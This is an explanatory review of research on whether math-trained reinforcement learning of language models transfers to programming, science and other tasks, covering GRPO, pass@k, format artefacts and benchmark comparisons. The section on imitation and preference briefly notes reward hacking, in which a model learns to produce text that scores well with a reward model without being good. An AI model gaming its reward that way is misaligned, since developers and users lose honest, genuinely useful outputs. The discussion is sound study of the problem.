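# Transfer of mathematics-trained reinforcement learning to coding and research tasks

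## What it means for math training to transfer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open chat models, introduced the name. Mathematics is the most common subject because a program can easily check a single numerical answer, and nobody has to read the working.

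A program can't score most of what people want from a language model, such as a good essay or a research idea worth a month of work. If training on math problems also makes a model better at these tasks, developers can keep improving its performance on them without a way to score them. Otherwise, the model gets better at contest problems, and developers need another way to improve the rest. *Transfer* is the usual term for a change in performance on kinds of tasks absent from the training. It can be negative, as when a model gets better at algebra and worse at conversation. Tasks of the trained kind are called in-domain, and all others out-of-domain.

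The first results published under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" gave little reason to expect much transfer. *Tulu 3* trained its models on math problems and on instructions with checkable constraints. The smaller of its two main models improved from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8.

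### One step of training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a much larger case. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of 512. Each attempt consisted of reasoning followed by an answer in a marked place. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), and later up to twice that.

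Then comes the verifier, the program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Here it was a set of rules, which compared math answers with a reference and ran code against test cases. Attempts that kept to the required layout earned a format reward as well. Nobody showed the model how to reason. Over the course of training its score on the 2024 AIME, an American contest exam, went from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The training problems included coding and logic, so this is not a pure case of math training.)

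To turn these verdicts into a change in the model, DeepSeek used GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. The score, or *advantage*, is

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each right attempt therefore gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the four right attempts more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely, and each right attempt counts three times as much as each wrong one. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, so the update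 also reinforces any mistake in the middle of a right attempt. Only averaging over thousands of problems corrects for this.

If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. For this reason, the later training stages in *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) left out problems that the model already solved more than 6 times in 16. The advantages are also all zero when no attempt is right. This is more troubling because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, those are the problems from which a model would need to learn something new. When results are mixed, rarer outcomes get larger advantages in magnitude, and a single success among 16 gets an advantage of +3.87. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*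 (2025) lists this tilt towards problems that are almost always or almost never solved among GRPO's biases.

### Imitation and preference

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate written solutions, often a stronger model's, by raising the probability of each token in them. SFT can therefore teach the model to write things it would never have produced by itself, whereas RLVR can only reweight what the model already writes occasionally. But the model also copies the habits in those solutions. Guo and colleagues left SFT out of R1-Zero's training because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

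*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of reward. In RLVR, the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise, so it can be computed only for questions with a reference answer. A reward model is a second model, trained on human preferences, that scores a whole response to any prompt without needing a reference answer.

Reward models this broad are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds, over a long run, texts that score well without being good. Guo and colleagues did not use reward models on reasoning problems at all. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, the finished successor to R1-Zero, they used preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure made hacking more likely. A later section discusses whether such rewards can do for open-ended answers what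 verifiers do for math.

### The ladder of target tasks

A math problem from a training set is convenient because the answer can be checked quickly, after a single sitting of reasoning, and because someone has already posed the question, knowing that it has an answer. The tasks where we might hope to see transfer lack these conveniences to varying degrees.

Contest programming gives up the least. The statement is precise and the answer fits on a page, but a program has to run before anyone knows whether it works. In the AceReason-Nemotron setup, checking 1,024 math answers took about 3.9 seconds and checking 1,024 programs about 552.4. The verdict is also less certain. Weak tests let faulty programs through and broken tests reject sound ones, and when Chen, Yang and colleagues mixed problems with such tests into the training, the results got worse. (The same team found that math training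 alone raised scores in contest programming, which the next section takes up.)

Repository-level software engineering tasks have a longer horizon. The model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools to read files, edit code and run tests inside a project that other people wrote. Guo and colleagues said they did little reinforcement learning on such tasks because evaluation was slow, and as a result DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at them than its predecessor. Real changes can take a long time. The research group Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex repository. The estimated work exceeded 24 hours on a small but growing fraction of contributor-days, each of which covers one contributor's changes on one day.

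The check is also less reliable for real software problems, where passing the tests doesn't always mean the job is done. SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, takes problems from open-source projects and counts one as solved when the project's tests pass. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on ability. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI, which examined benchmarks of this type, notes that the tests were often written to validate one particular change, so an equally good alternative may fail.

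Open-ended tasks such as advice, explanation and essays have no reference answer, so a human or machine must judge the output. Guo and colleagues name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. These tasks again have a short horizon, so they are not simply a harder version of software engineering, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

Research lacks the features that make math problems easy to train on. The work takes weeks or longer, a result may have no quick test, and the researcher has to choose the question, which may turn out to have no answer or to be of no interest. Mathematical proofs are the part of research most like those problems, since a proof can still be right or wrong. But proving a given statement is a smaller task than deciding which statement to prove.

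### Counting successes

Papers throughout the literature use two measures. *Pass@1* is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and *pass@N* (usually written pass@k) is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. The two can differ widely. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

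They also gave the standard way to estimate pass@N. Draw n attempts, count the c right ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of N among them includes at least one of the c:

pass@N = 1 − C(n − c, N) ÷ C(n, N),

averaged over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the problem above, with 4 right in 16, pass@1 is 25%. Pass@4 is 1 − 495 ÷ 1,820, or about 73%.

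At large N, pass@N approximates *coverage*, the share of problems a model can solve at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR and found that the trained models scored higher at pass@1 but lower at large N. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts scored about 9 points higher before RLVR than after. With so many attempts, a model might reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so the team read the attempts on the hardest GSM8K problems that the untrained model could solve. For 24 of 25, they found at least one sound derivation. This evidence suggests that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Chen, Yang and colleagues report the opposite for their own model, which after training on math and code stayed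 about 10 points ahead of its starting point on contest programming at up to 1,024 attempts. The disagreement is unresolved, and the two teams started from different kinds of model.

For transfer, though, reliability may be most of what matters. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is useful when a program can pick out the success. Nobody has such a program for essays or research plans, so a model that gets them right the first time is far more useful than one that succeeds only once in many attempts.

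### Where the model starts

The *starting model* is the model before the training under study. Experiments use three kinds, and each can make results misleading in a different way. A raw base model has learned only to continue text. A chat model, such as the one *Tulu 3* started from, has also been trained to follow instructions. A distilled model, such as the one AceReason-Nemotron started from, has gone through SFT on a stronger reasoning model's solutions.

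When training starts from a raw base model, better formatting can be mistaken for transfer. Such a model may put the right answer where the scoring program doesn't look, or keep generating text without giving a final answer. Training on math rewards fixes this very quickly. The reward in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) checked only whether the text between two answer tags was correct, and this was enough for a raw base model to learn the expected format early in training. The better formatting then carries over to every other benchmark scored by a similar program, where it can raise scores even if the model hasn't improved at the underlying task.

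In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of the apparent gain from math training comes from answer format. When a common scoring program that reads only answers inside a typeset box was used on 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, a model with seven billion parameters seemed to gain 30.6 points from math training. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that also accepts answers stated in plain words, the gain was 9.8 points. Across four such pairs of models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside math, format accounted for 82% of the apparent gain. On a pair with 32 billion parameters, it accounted for only about 2%, because that base model already boxed its answers when asked. Format doesn't explain all of the gain in smaller models either. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors of a four-billion-parameter base model on a math benchmark and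 found that only 1.8% of its responses were misformatted before training, while math training cut reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6%. The size of the format effect depends on the model, the prompt and the scoring program, so if a study starts from a base model and doesn't report the effect, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from format.

A related problem is that a model that already reasons at length may run out of tokens before it finishes. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they started from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. With more tokens, the starting models closed most of that gap without the additional training. If a model was distilled, its teacher may also have passed on programming skill along with math skill, so math training could be bringing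 out coding ability that came from the teacher.

### Cause and prediction

Whether math training transfers can be a causal question or a predictive one. The causal question is whether training a model only on math improves it at other tasks. The predictive question is whether models that get better at math also get better at research, for whatever reason.

A model's scores in math and other areas can rise together without the math training having caused the other gains. Companies improve many things at once, and a larger model with more varied training may get better at everything. DeepSeek-R1 is a small example. Between an early version and the final one, its AIME score rose from 59.0 to 79.8, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 50.1 to 87.6. Guo and colleagues also published scores for the stages in between. About two thirds of the AlpacaEval gain came in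 the last stage, when they added training on general prompts with preference rewards and the AIME score changed by less than two points.

Controlled training experiments provide the best evidence of causation. They hold the starting model and the training method fixed and vary only the problems or the reward. Even these experiments need care, because most comparisons between RLVR and reward-model training change the prompts and the reward together, as Yin and colleagues point out. Comparing a published model with its starting model provides weaker evidence of the same kind, which is useful as long as every step between the two is documented. Theory can help predict when transfer should occur, and therefore which experiments would be informative.

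These experiments mostly use small models on short tasks, so they don't settle whether math performance predicts the ability to do research, which involves stronger models and longer tasks. Testing that requires checking whether the systems that lead in math also do good research, starting with the mathematical results of 2026. Because companies seldom publish their full training recipes, this comparison reveals little about whether math training causes research ability, but forecasters still need it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the aim of building an automated AI researcher, and judging how near that is requires knowing how well high math scores predict research ability, whatever the cause.

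## Experiments on transfer from math to programming problems

Contest programming is the easiest place to look for transfer because it is the target task most like math. The standard benchmark is LiveCodeBench, which uses recent problems from contest sites such as AtCoder and LeetCode and runs each submitted program against test cases. Version 5 (v5) covers August 2024 to January 2025, and version 6 (v6) covers the next three months. Two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, require short Python functions and are much easier.

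### Training on math first

The best-known positive result comes from AceReason-Nemotron, a set of models that Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA trained for both math and code. Checking a program took about 140 times as long as checking a math answer. At the 1,024 attempts per step used in the first stage of training, checking a thousand steps would take about an hour for math and more than six days for code. To save time, the team trained on the two subjects separately, starting with math.

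They assembled about 49,000 problems in algebra, combinatorics, number theory and geometry, leaving out proofs, multiple-choice questions and anything with a long or complicated answer. DeepSeek-R1 attempted each problem up to eight times, and they kept only the problems where its most common answer was correct. Many of the problems that R1 never solved were ambiguous or badly scanned. They also dropped problems that R1 could answer in fewer than 2,000 tokens.

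The NVIDIA team started with two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters (7B and 14B), that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's solutions. The team raised the limit on the length of an attempt from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000. The 7B model got worse at first because it had to fit its reasoning into 8,000 tokens, and it took between 1,000 and 2,000 steps to recover. After the limit doubled, its average attempt grew from about 4,000 tokens to 6,500 within 500 steps, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 55% to 62%.

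Reinforcement learning on math, with no code, raised the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench v5 from 37.6 to 44.4 and the 14B model's from 53.1 to 58.9 (58.6 in the team's stage-by-stage results). The gains on v6 were about half as large, from 34.1 to 37.6 for the 7B model and from 47.9 to 50.9 for the 14B model. The models are less likely to have already seen the v6 problems, which are newer, so the larger v5 gains may not be typical.

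Chen and colleagues also sorted the v5 problems by topic, using LeetCode's tags and having an OpenAI model label the AtCoder problems. Scores improved on every topic, with especially strong gains in math, counting and combinatorics. Those gains would make sense if the model were applying mathematical techniques to programming. The gains on other topics need a different explanation, such as the model getting better at working through long problems.

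The team then trained the models on 8,520 contest programming problems, with a reward of 1 only if the program passed every test. This raised the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench v5 to 51.8 and the 14B model's to 61.1, while their AIME scores moved by a point or less. Math training therefore accounted for about half of the 7B model's total gain on v5 and two thirds of the 14B model's, but only 35% and 43% on v6. These shares depend on the order of training, since the easy improvements come from whichever subject is trained first. Code training also led to a higher LiveCodeBench score when it started from the math-trained model.

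### An old skill or a new one

This result is harder to interpret because the starting models were distilled from R1, and math training may only have revived programming skill they gained that way. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes models distilled from R1 as having learned from samples of both math and code reasoning. An experiment could show that math training creates programming skill only if its starting model had never learned to program, and none of the experiments in this section used such a model.

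Chen and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), warning that SFT on one subject can make a model forget others. Their example is OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, which learned from written math solutions alone and scored 76.3 on the 2024 AIME but only 19.3 on LiveCodeBench v5. We would need to know the model's coding score before this training to tell whether it forgot anything. Chen and colleagues don't say which model it started from, and Liu and colleagues list it as a separate distillation alongside the DeepSeek ones. If it never learned from R1's code reasoning, it may have had little coding ability to lose. A fair test would apply math-only SFT to the same distilled 14B model that scored 53.1.

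A newer experiment suggests that imitation need not hurt coding performance. *ROSS* (2026) further trained a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters on the model's own earlier attempts at math problems. Its scores rose on every code benchmark in the comparison. Imitating all the successful attempts raised them more than the ROSS method, which selects what the model learns from. The source of the solutions may matter more than whether the training is imitation or reinforcement learning, since OpenMath-Nemotron imitated another model's solutions and the Qwen model imitated its own.

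Liu and colleagues repeated the math training on a model that started out better at programming. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's answers to 247,000 math prompts and 136,000 code prompts. Math-only reinforcement learning then raised its score from 48.8 to 53.5 on LiveCodeBench v5 and from 43.8 to 48.0 on v6. A version with less fine-tuning started 5.5 points behind on v5 but was only 1.6 points behind after the third stage of math training, so math training still improves programming in a stronger starting model, but by less.

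Transfer is also sensitive to settings unrelated to programming. After the second stage, training at three different sampling temperatures (which control how varied the attempts are) gave v5 scores of 50.1, 52.1 and 51.6. Scores differ more among other teams' models. Liu and colleagues report v5 scores of 43.6 for Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and 34.3 for AReal-boba-RL-7B, two models whose reinforcement learning used only math. The distilled 7B model from which such projects often start scores 37.6, so if AReal-boba-RL started there, its programming got slightly worse.

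The math-trained models in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* kept an advantage on LiveCodeBench at up to 128 attempts. This is some evidence that math training widened the range of programming problems the models could solve, and did not just reduce mistakes on problems they could already solve.

Most of the coding gain came in the second stage of training, when the token limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000. After 1,200 steps at the lower limit, the model scored 48.4 on v5, no better than before. Math training may therefore have taught the model to make good use of long reasoning, which is as useful for programs as for proofs. Some of the gain could also come from learning to finish within the token limit. Liu and colleagues normally tested with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and doubling it raised the math-trained model's score from 53.5 to 54.5, so a few answers were still running over. Testing the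 starting model at the doubled limit as well would show how much of the gain comes from finishing.

### Math-only against code-only training

*Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning models, has the cleanest comparison of math training and code training as ways to improve programming. Mistral trained a 24B model on math alone and, in a separate run, on code alone.

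| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 22.7 |
| Math only | 62.5 | 38.3 |
| Code only | 49.7 | 42.7 |

Math training raised the coding score by 15.6 points, or 78% of the 20.0 points gained from code training, a much larger effect than NVIDIA's. Code training produced 58% of math training's gain on the AIME. Mistral describes the initial model only as the starting checkpoint, but its scores are far below the 65.4 and 52.2 of the 24B model that Mistral fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. The initial model probably had no such fine-tuning, in which case math training can help with programming contest problems even when the model hasn't been trained on a stronger model's code reasoning.

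The result comes from one run per subject, and part of the gain may come from better formatting. Under Mistral's reward rules, an attempt in the wrong format earned nothing, a correct format earned 0.1, and a correct answer earned another 0.9. Math and code problems shared the same system prompt and rules for marking off the reasoning. A model could learn those rules from math and score higher on code without getting better at programming.

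*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reported a stronger asymmetry in a small model trained to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on math candidates also improved its choices among programs, while training on programs barely improved its choices in math. One explanation in the paper is that unit tests give a noisier reward than checked math answers.

*GlyphBench* (2026) reports a similar observation on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. With 100 training problems in each subject, the reward rose quickly on math and then levelled off, while learning on code was slower and noisier. The transfer tests in that study used general reasoning puzzles, not programming. Liu and colleagues also found that code training was more stable when it came after math. Part of math's value for training may therefore come from its clean rewards, regardless of what the problems are about.

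Mistral tried giving programs partial credit for the share of tests they passed. Training went faster and discarded a third as much data, because fewer groups of attempts had identical rewards. But after 250 steps the model was about 2% worse on LiveCodeBench than with all-or-nothing rewards. Mistral suspects that partial credit reinforces wrong solutions.

### Why some code scores fall

The results so far are mostly positive, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, concluded that math training often harms programming. They trained both the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B on math, code and logic puzzles, separately and in combination. For math they used 10,000 competition-style problems from DeepScaleR and 10,000 CountDown problems, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The scores on the two programming benchmarks are below.

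| Math training data | Base, HumanEval | Base, MBPP | Chat, HumanEval | Chat, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 64.8 | 82.9 | 62.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 82.0 | 39.2 | 78.1 | 53.6 |
| CountDown | 23.8 | 35.4 | 79.9 | 61.2 |
| Both | 66.5 | 62.0 | 80.5 | 54.4 |

After DeepScaleR training, the base model gained 12 points on HumanEval and lost 26 on MBPP, although both benchmarks involve writing short Python functions. A real change in programming ability seems unlikely to explain both results.

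In another experiment, Li and colleagues took a base model trained on puzzles and tested it with three prompt templates. A template is the standard text that wraps each question and specifies how the model should lay out its answer. The model's HumanEval score stayed between 60 and 64, but its MBPP score was 3.0, 64.4 or 51.8 depending on the template. Changing the template alone moved the MBPP score by up to 61 points, so we can't conclude much from a fall of 26.

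The chat model's results deserve more weight because it already follows instructions. Its scores fell on both benchmarks after training on each set of math problems. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the five-point fall after training on DeepScaleR amounts to eight problems, but the nine-point fall on MBPP is harder to dismiss. Math training probably made this model somewhat worse at easy programming tasks.

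Adding code to the training mix removed the problem. The base model averaged 75.1 on the two benchmarks after training on math and code together, against 74.0 after code alone and 64.2 after math alone. Math with puzzles was the worst combination, at 44.9. A developer who can check some programs may therefore not need to choose between math and code.

Large gains on these easy benchmarks call for as much caution as losses. Yin and colleagues found that a base model's HumanEval score rose by 24.4 points after reinforcement learning on math with a verifier, and by 23.8 points after training on chat prompts with a reward model. The model therefore did not need math training to make a gain of about this size.

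### Difficulty and pretraining

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in math, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting a program's output from its input, or its input from its output) and tables. They trained the 7B and 32B base models of Qwen2.5 separately on 3,000 problems from each domain and tested each resulting model on all six domains.

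Performance on math, code and science improved readily after training on other domains, but performance on logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the training included problems from the same domain. Among the coding benchmarks, training on other domains improved results on the easy ones and helped much less on LiveCodeBench. The pattern was nearly the same for the 32B model as for the 7B model.

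Cheng and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning on almost any subject could draw out Qwen2.5's abilities in math, code and science because the model had seen so much of all three in pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text, while less familiar domains had to be learned. If so, math training would help with programming because the model had already learned a lot about code. This is consistent with the evidence from the starting models in the NVIDIA experiments.

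But Cheng and colleagues did not vary the pretraining, and the domains differ in other ways. Answers in logic and simulation have to appear in special tags or code blocks, which training on math does not reward. The team tried to limit such effects by training every model until its scores stopped rising. Scores on table questions rose little, even though these questions use the same boxed answers as math, so format can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would compare base models pretrained on different amounts of code.

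The difficulty of the math problems also matters. In another Guru experiment, the 7B model trained for 200 steps on either ordinary or harder math. The harder problems gave a higher AIME score (21.7 against 15.8) but a lower HumanEval score (73.1 against 82.3). LiveCodeBench scores hardly differed, at 10.7 and 11.1. Chen and colleagues also found that, late in training, the 2,200 hardest problems gave better math results than the full set of 49,000. Choosing the problems that work best for math may therefore make the training less useful for writing simple programs.

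The Guru experiments and those of Li and colleagues may have found so little benefit because both capped attempts at about 8,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues also saw no coding gain at that length. The teams used different starting models, so the cap may not be the cause, but experiments that stop at 8,000 tokens can't rule out gains from longer reasoning.

A 2026 follow-up on Guru's data tried to measure transfer during the training itself. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, compared gradients, which give the direction in which training on each domain pushes the model's weights. If η is the size of a small training step on math, then

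code loss after the step ≈ code loss before − η × (math gradient · code gradient).

When the gradients for math and code point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and a training step on math also reduces the loss on code. When they are perpendicular, the step has almost no effect on code, and when they point in opposite directions, it increases the loss. The math and code gradients aligned poorly with those for every other domain, and worst with each other. In separate training runs, math was also among the least useful sources of training data. Training on 1,000 math problems raised simulation accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 14.6 points for 1,000 table problems.

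Yang and colleagues again attribute the result to pretraining. They argue that their main model, Qwen3-1.7B, had already seen so much math and code that more training on either mostly improves an already strong skill and contributes little to other skills. This is compatible with the Guru hypothesis, because a domain the model knows well could improve easily through training on other domains, even if training on it does little for them.

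The gradient comparison is hard to reconcile with Mistral's result, where training on math gave most of the benefit of training on code, but it is the weaker evidence. It predicts the effect of one small training step, whereas Mistral measured programming performance after a full training run. It also looks only at the last four layers of small models, and it missed some transfer in the team's own experiments. When the team gave math and code less training time than the other domains, scores on both held up or improved.

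Starting from a base model, math-only training still produces lower coding scores than training on a broad mix of domains. Cheng and colleagues' 7B model, trained on all six domains, scored 16.5 on LiveCodeBench, while two math-focused models from the same base, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, scored 5.5 and 6.7. At 32B, the corresponding scores were 29.3, 22.0 and 19.8, a proportionally smaller gap.

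### From contests to software

Programming contest problems resemble math problems in most ways that matter for training. Cheng and colleagues reprint an AtCoder problem in which the program must calculate a contestant's rating after up to 100 contests. The problem statement gives the exact rule for each update, bounds on every input and a worked example. Chen and colleagues made their training problems even more like math by removing those with several acceptable outputs and those that require the program to interact with a judge.

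*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes 1,000 training tasks that, like software work, begin with an existing program. Each gives the model a real project, frozen at one point in its history, and a request for a change. Hidden tests check the change, and other tests check that what worked before still works. The model has to find where to make the change in code it did not write, and a correct algorithm is not enough if it breaks something else.

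None of the math-only experiments above measures those skills. The closest evidence is in AceReason-Nemotron's results by topic. Problems about simulation, strings and graphs depended more on careful implementation, and much of the improvement on them came from the code-only stage. Most software involves far more of this implementation work than counting or combinatorics.

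## Experiments on transfer from math to other subjects

Programming is so similar to math that gains in programming are weak evidence of transfer to other subjects. Three teams have trained models on math and then tested them on science, medicine, planning, law, finance and following instructions. As with math and programming, software can score every test in this section.

The results look contradictory, partly because of how the teams scored their models before training. The first team found that math training improved its model on all eight benchmarks outside math. The second team trained the same model on nearly the same problems and saw scores fall on six of fourteen benchmarks. The third concluded that math training helps with code but not with subjects that depend on knowledge.

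### Reinforcement learning and imitation on the same problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 math problems. They trained one with GRPO for 140 steps, rewarding correct final answers. They trained the other with SFT on a filtered set of Qwen3-32B's solutions to the same problems.

| Benchmark | Start | RL | SFT |
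|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
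| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both versions improved by about the same amount on contest math. Outside math, the reinforcement learning version improved on all eight benchmarks, though by less than a point on IFEval, while the SFT version got worse on six of them.

Some of the SFT losses are too large to be losses of knowledge. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50. A score of 2.3 means that the model almost never gave an answer the scoring program could use. In one example of how this can happen, the team asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request first, with nothing before it. The reinforcement learning version did so, but the SFT version began by reasoning about the task, got stuck, and produced more than 3,000 tokens of repetition.

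The team also tested the SFT version with its written reasoning switched off. Its MC-TACO score rose from 38.2 to 66.1, close to its original score, so the model had kept its common-sense ability. IFEval stayed low, at 41.4, and the AIME score dropped to 16.0. Broader training data didn't prevent the damage. When the team ran SFT on 232,000 examples that included chemistry and business as well as math, IFEval fell to 31.7 and HaluEval to 10.8.

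### The Transferability Index

To put transfer into one number, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. It starts from the relative gain on each benchmark:

relative gain = (score after − score before) ÷ score before.

The index then compares the average relative gain on a group of benchmarks outside math with the average on math:

index = 100 × (average relative gain outside math ÷ average relative gain on math).

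An index of 100 means scores outside math grew by the same proportion as math scores. If math scores rose, a negative index means the other scores fell on average. The team calculated the index separately for "other reasoning" (science, programming, planning and healthcare exams) and for the remaining four benchmarks, which they called non-reasoning.

For the reinforcement learning version, the relative gains in math were 3.28 on AIME 2024, 3.09 on AIME 2025, 0.45 on MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition problems) and 0.21 on OlympiadBench, for an average of 1.76. In other reasoning they were 0.35 on GPQA-Diamond, 0.37 on LiveCodeBench, 5.11 on ACPBench and 0.07 on HEAD-QA, for an average of 1.48. The index is therefore 100 × 1.48 ÷ 1.76, or about 84. (The paper gives 79.6, which its table of scores doesn't quite reproduce.)

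The index of 84 is high mostly because of ACPBench. Without that benchmark, the average relative gain in other reasoning is 0.26 and the index is about 15.

The relative gain on ACPBench is so large because the starting model scored only 10.7. The team used only the multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would normally score higher, so the model probably failed to answer in the expected form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a starting model scored 13% on MATH-500 largely because it did not follow the template from which the scoring program extracted answers. Its score rose to at least 55% after training that included no problems from that benchmark.

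The index also fails at comparing reinforcement learning with SFT, which was the purpose of the experiment. The SFT version's index for other reasoning, calculated from the same table, is about 86, slightly higher than the reinforcement learning version's, even though SFT made the model worse at programming and healthcare questions. With written reasoning switched off, the SFT version's index is about 740, because the index divides by the gain in math, which was small. Without ACPBench, the index is about zero for the SFT version with reasoning on and 15 for the reinforcement learning version. Leaving out ACPBench therefore makes the evidence for strong transfer much weaker, but gives clearer evidence that reinforcement learning transfers better than SFT.

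The same problem affects the non-reasoning benchmarks, but less severely. The reinforcement learning version has an index of about 29 on them, which falls to about 5 without CoQA, where the starting score was 10.0. The SFT version has an index of about −41 with CoQA and −37 without it, so its losses don't depend on that one benchmark.

### Why imitation lost more

In the version for the 2026 ICML conference, after further experiments, Huan and colleagues identified *on-policy* training as the key to transfer, whether the signal comes from rewards or from imitation. This explanation replaced the obvious reading in 2025, that reinforcement learning generalises and SFT doesn't. Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just produced itself. GRPO always works this way, while SFT on Qwen3-32B's solutions is off-policy because another model wrote them.

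This fits the result in the previous section, where a Qwen3.6 model improved at code after imitating its own successful math solutions. A developer who wants to keep a model's other abilities may therefore not need reinforcement learning, provided the model learns from its own outputs.

The original comparison also used a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, that was fifty times as high for SFT. The SFT run was short, with only one and a half passes through the data. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), performance outside the training subject can fall at first, then recover and improve if SFT on long reasoning continues, so a model tested early may look worse than it would later. The data and the starting model also matter, and it is unknown whether the 14B model would have recovered.

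### A second run on the same problems

In October 2026 a team at Berkeley repeated much of this experiment. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, took the math problems from the earlier study, about 48,000 by their count, and trained Qwen3-14B-Base on them with GRPO for 200 steps. They gave the same training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model from Google. (Ziheng Cheng is the first author. The Guru experiments in the previous section came from a different team, led by Zhoujun Cheng.)

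The table shows how many points each model gained or lost. The 140-step run is the one by Huan and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Qwen, 140 steps | Qwen, 200 steps | Gemma, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +42.7 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | not tested | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
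| HEAD-QA | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| CoQA | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| MC-TACO | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| IFEval | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |
| ToolUse (calling a tool correctly) | not tested | −8.2 | +9.3 |

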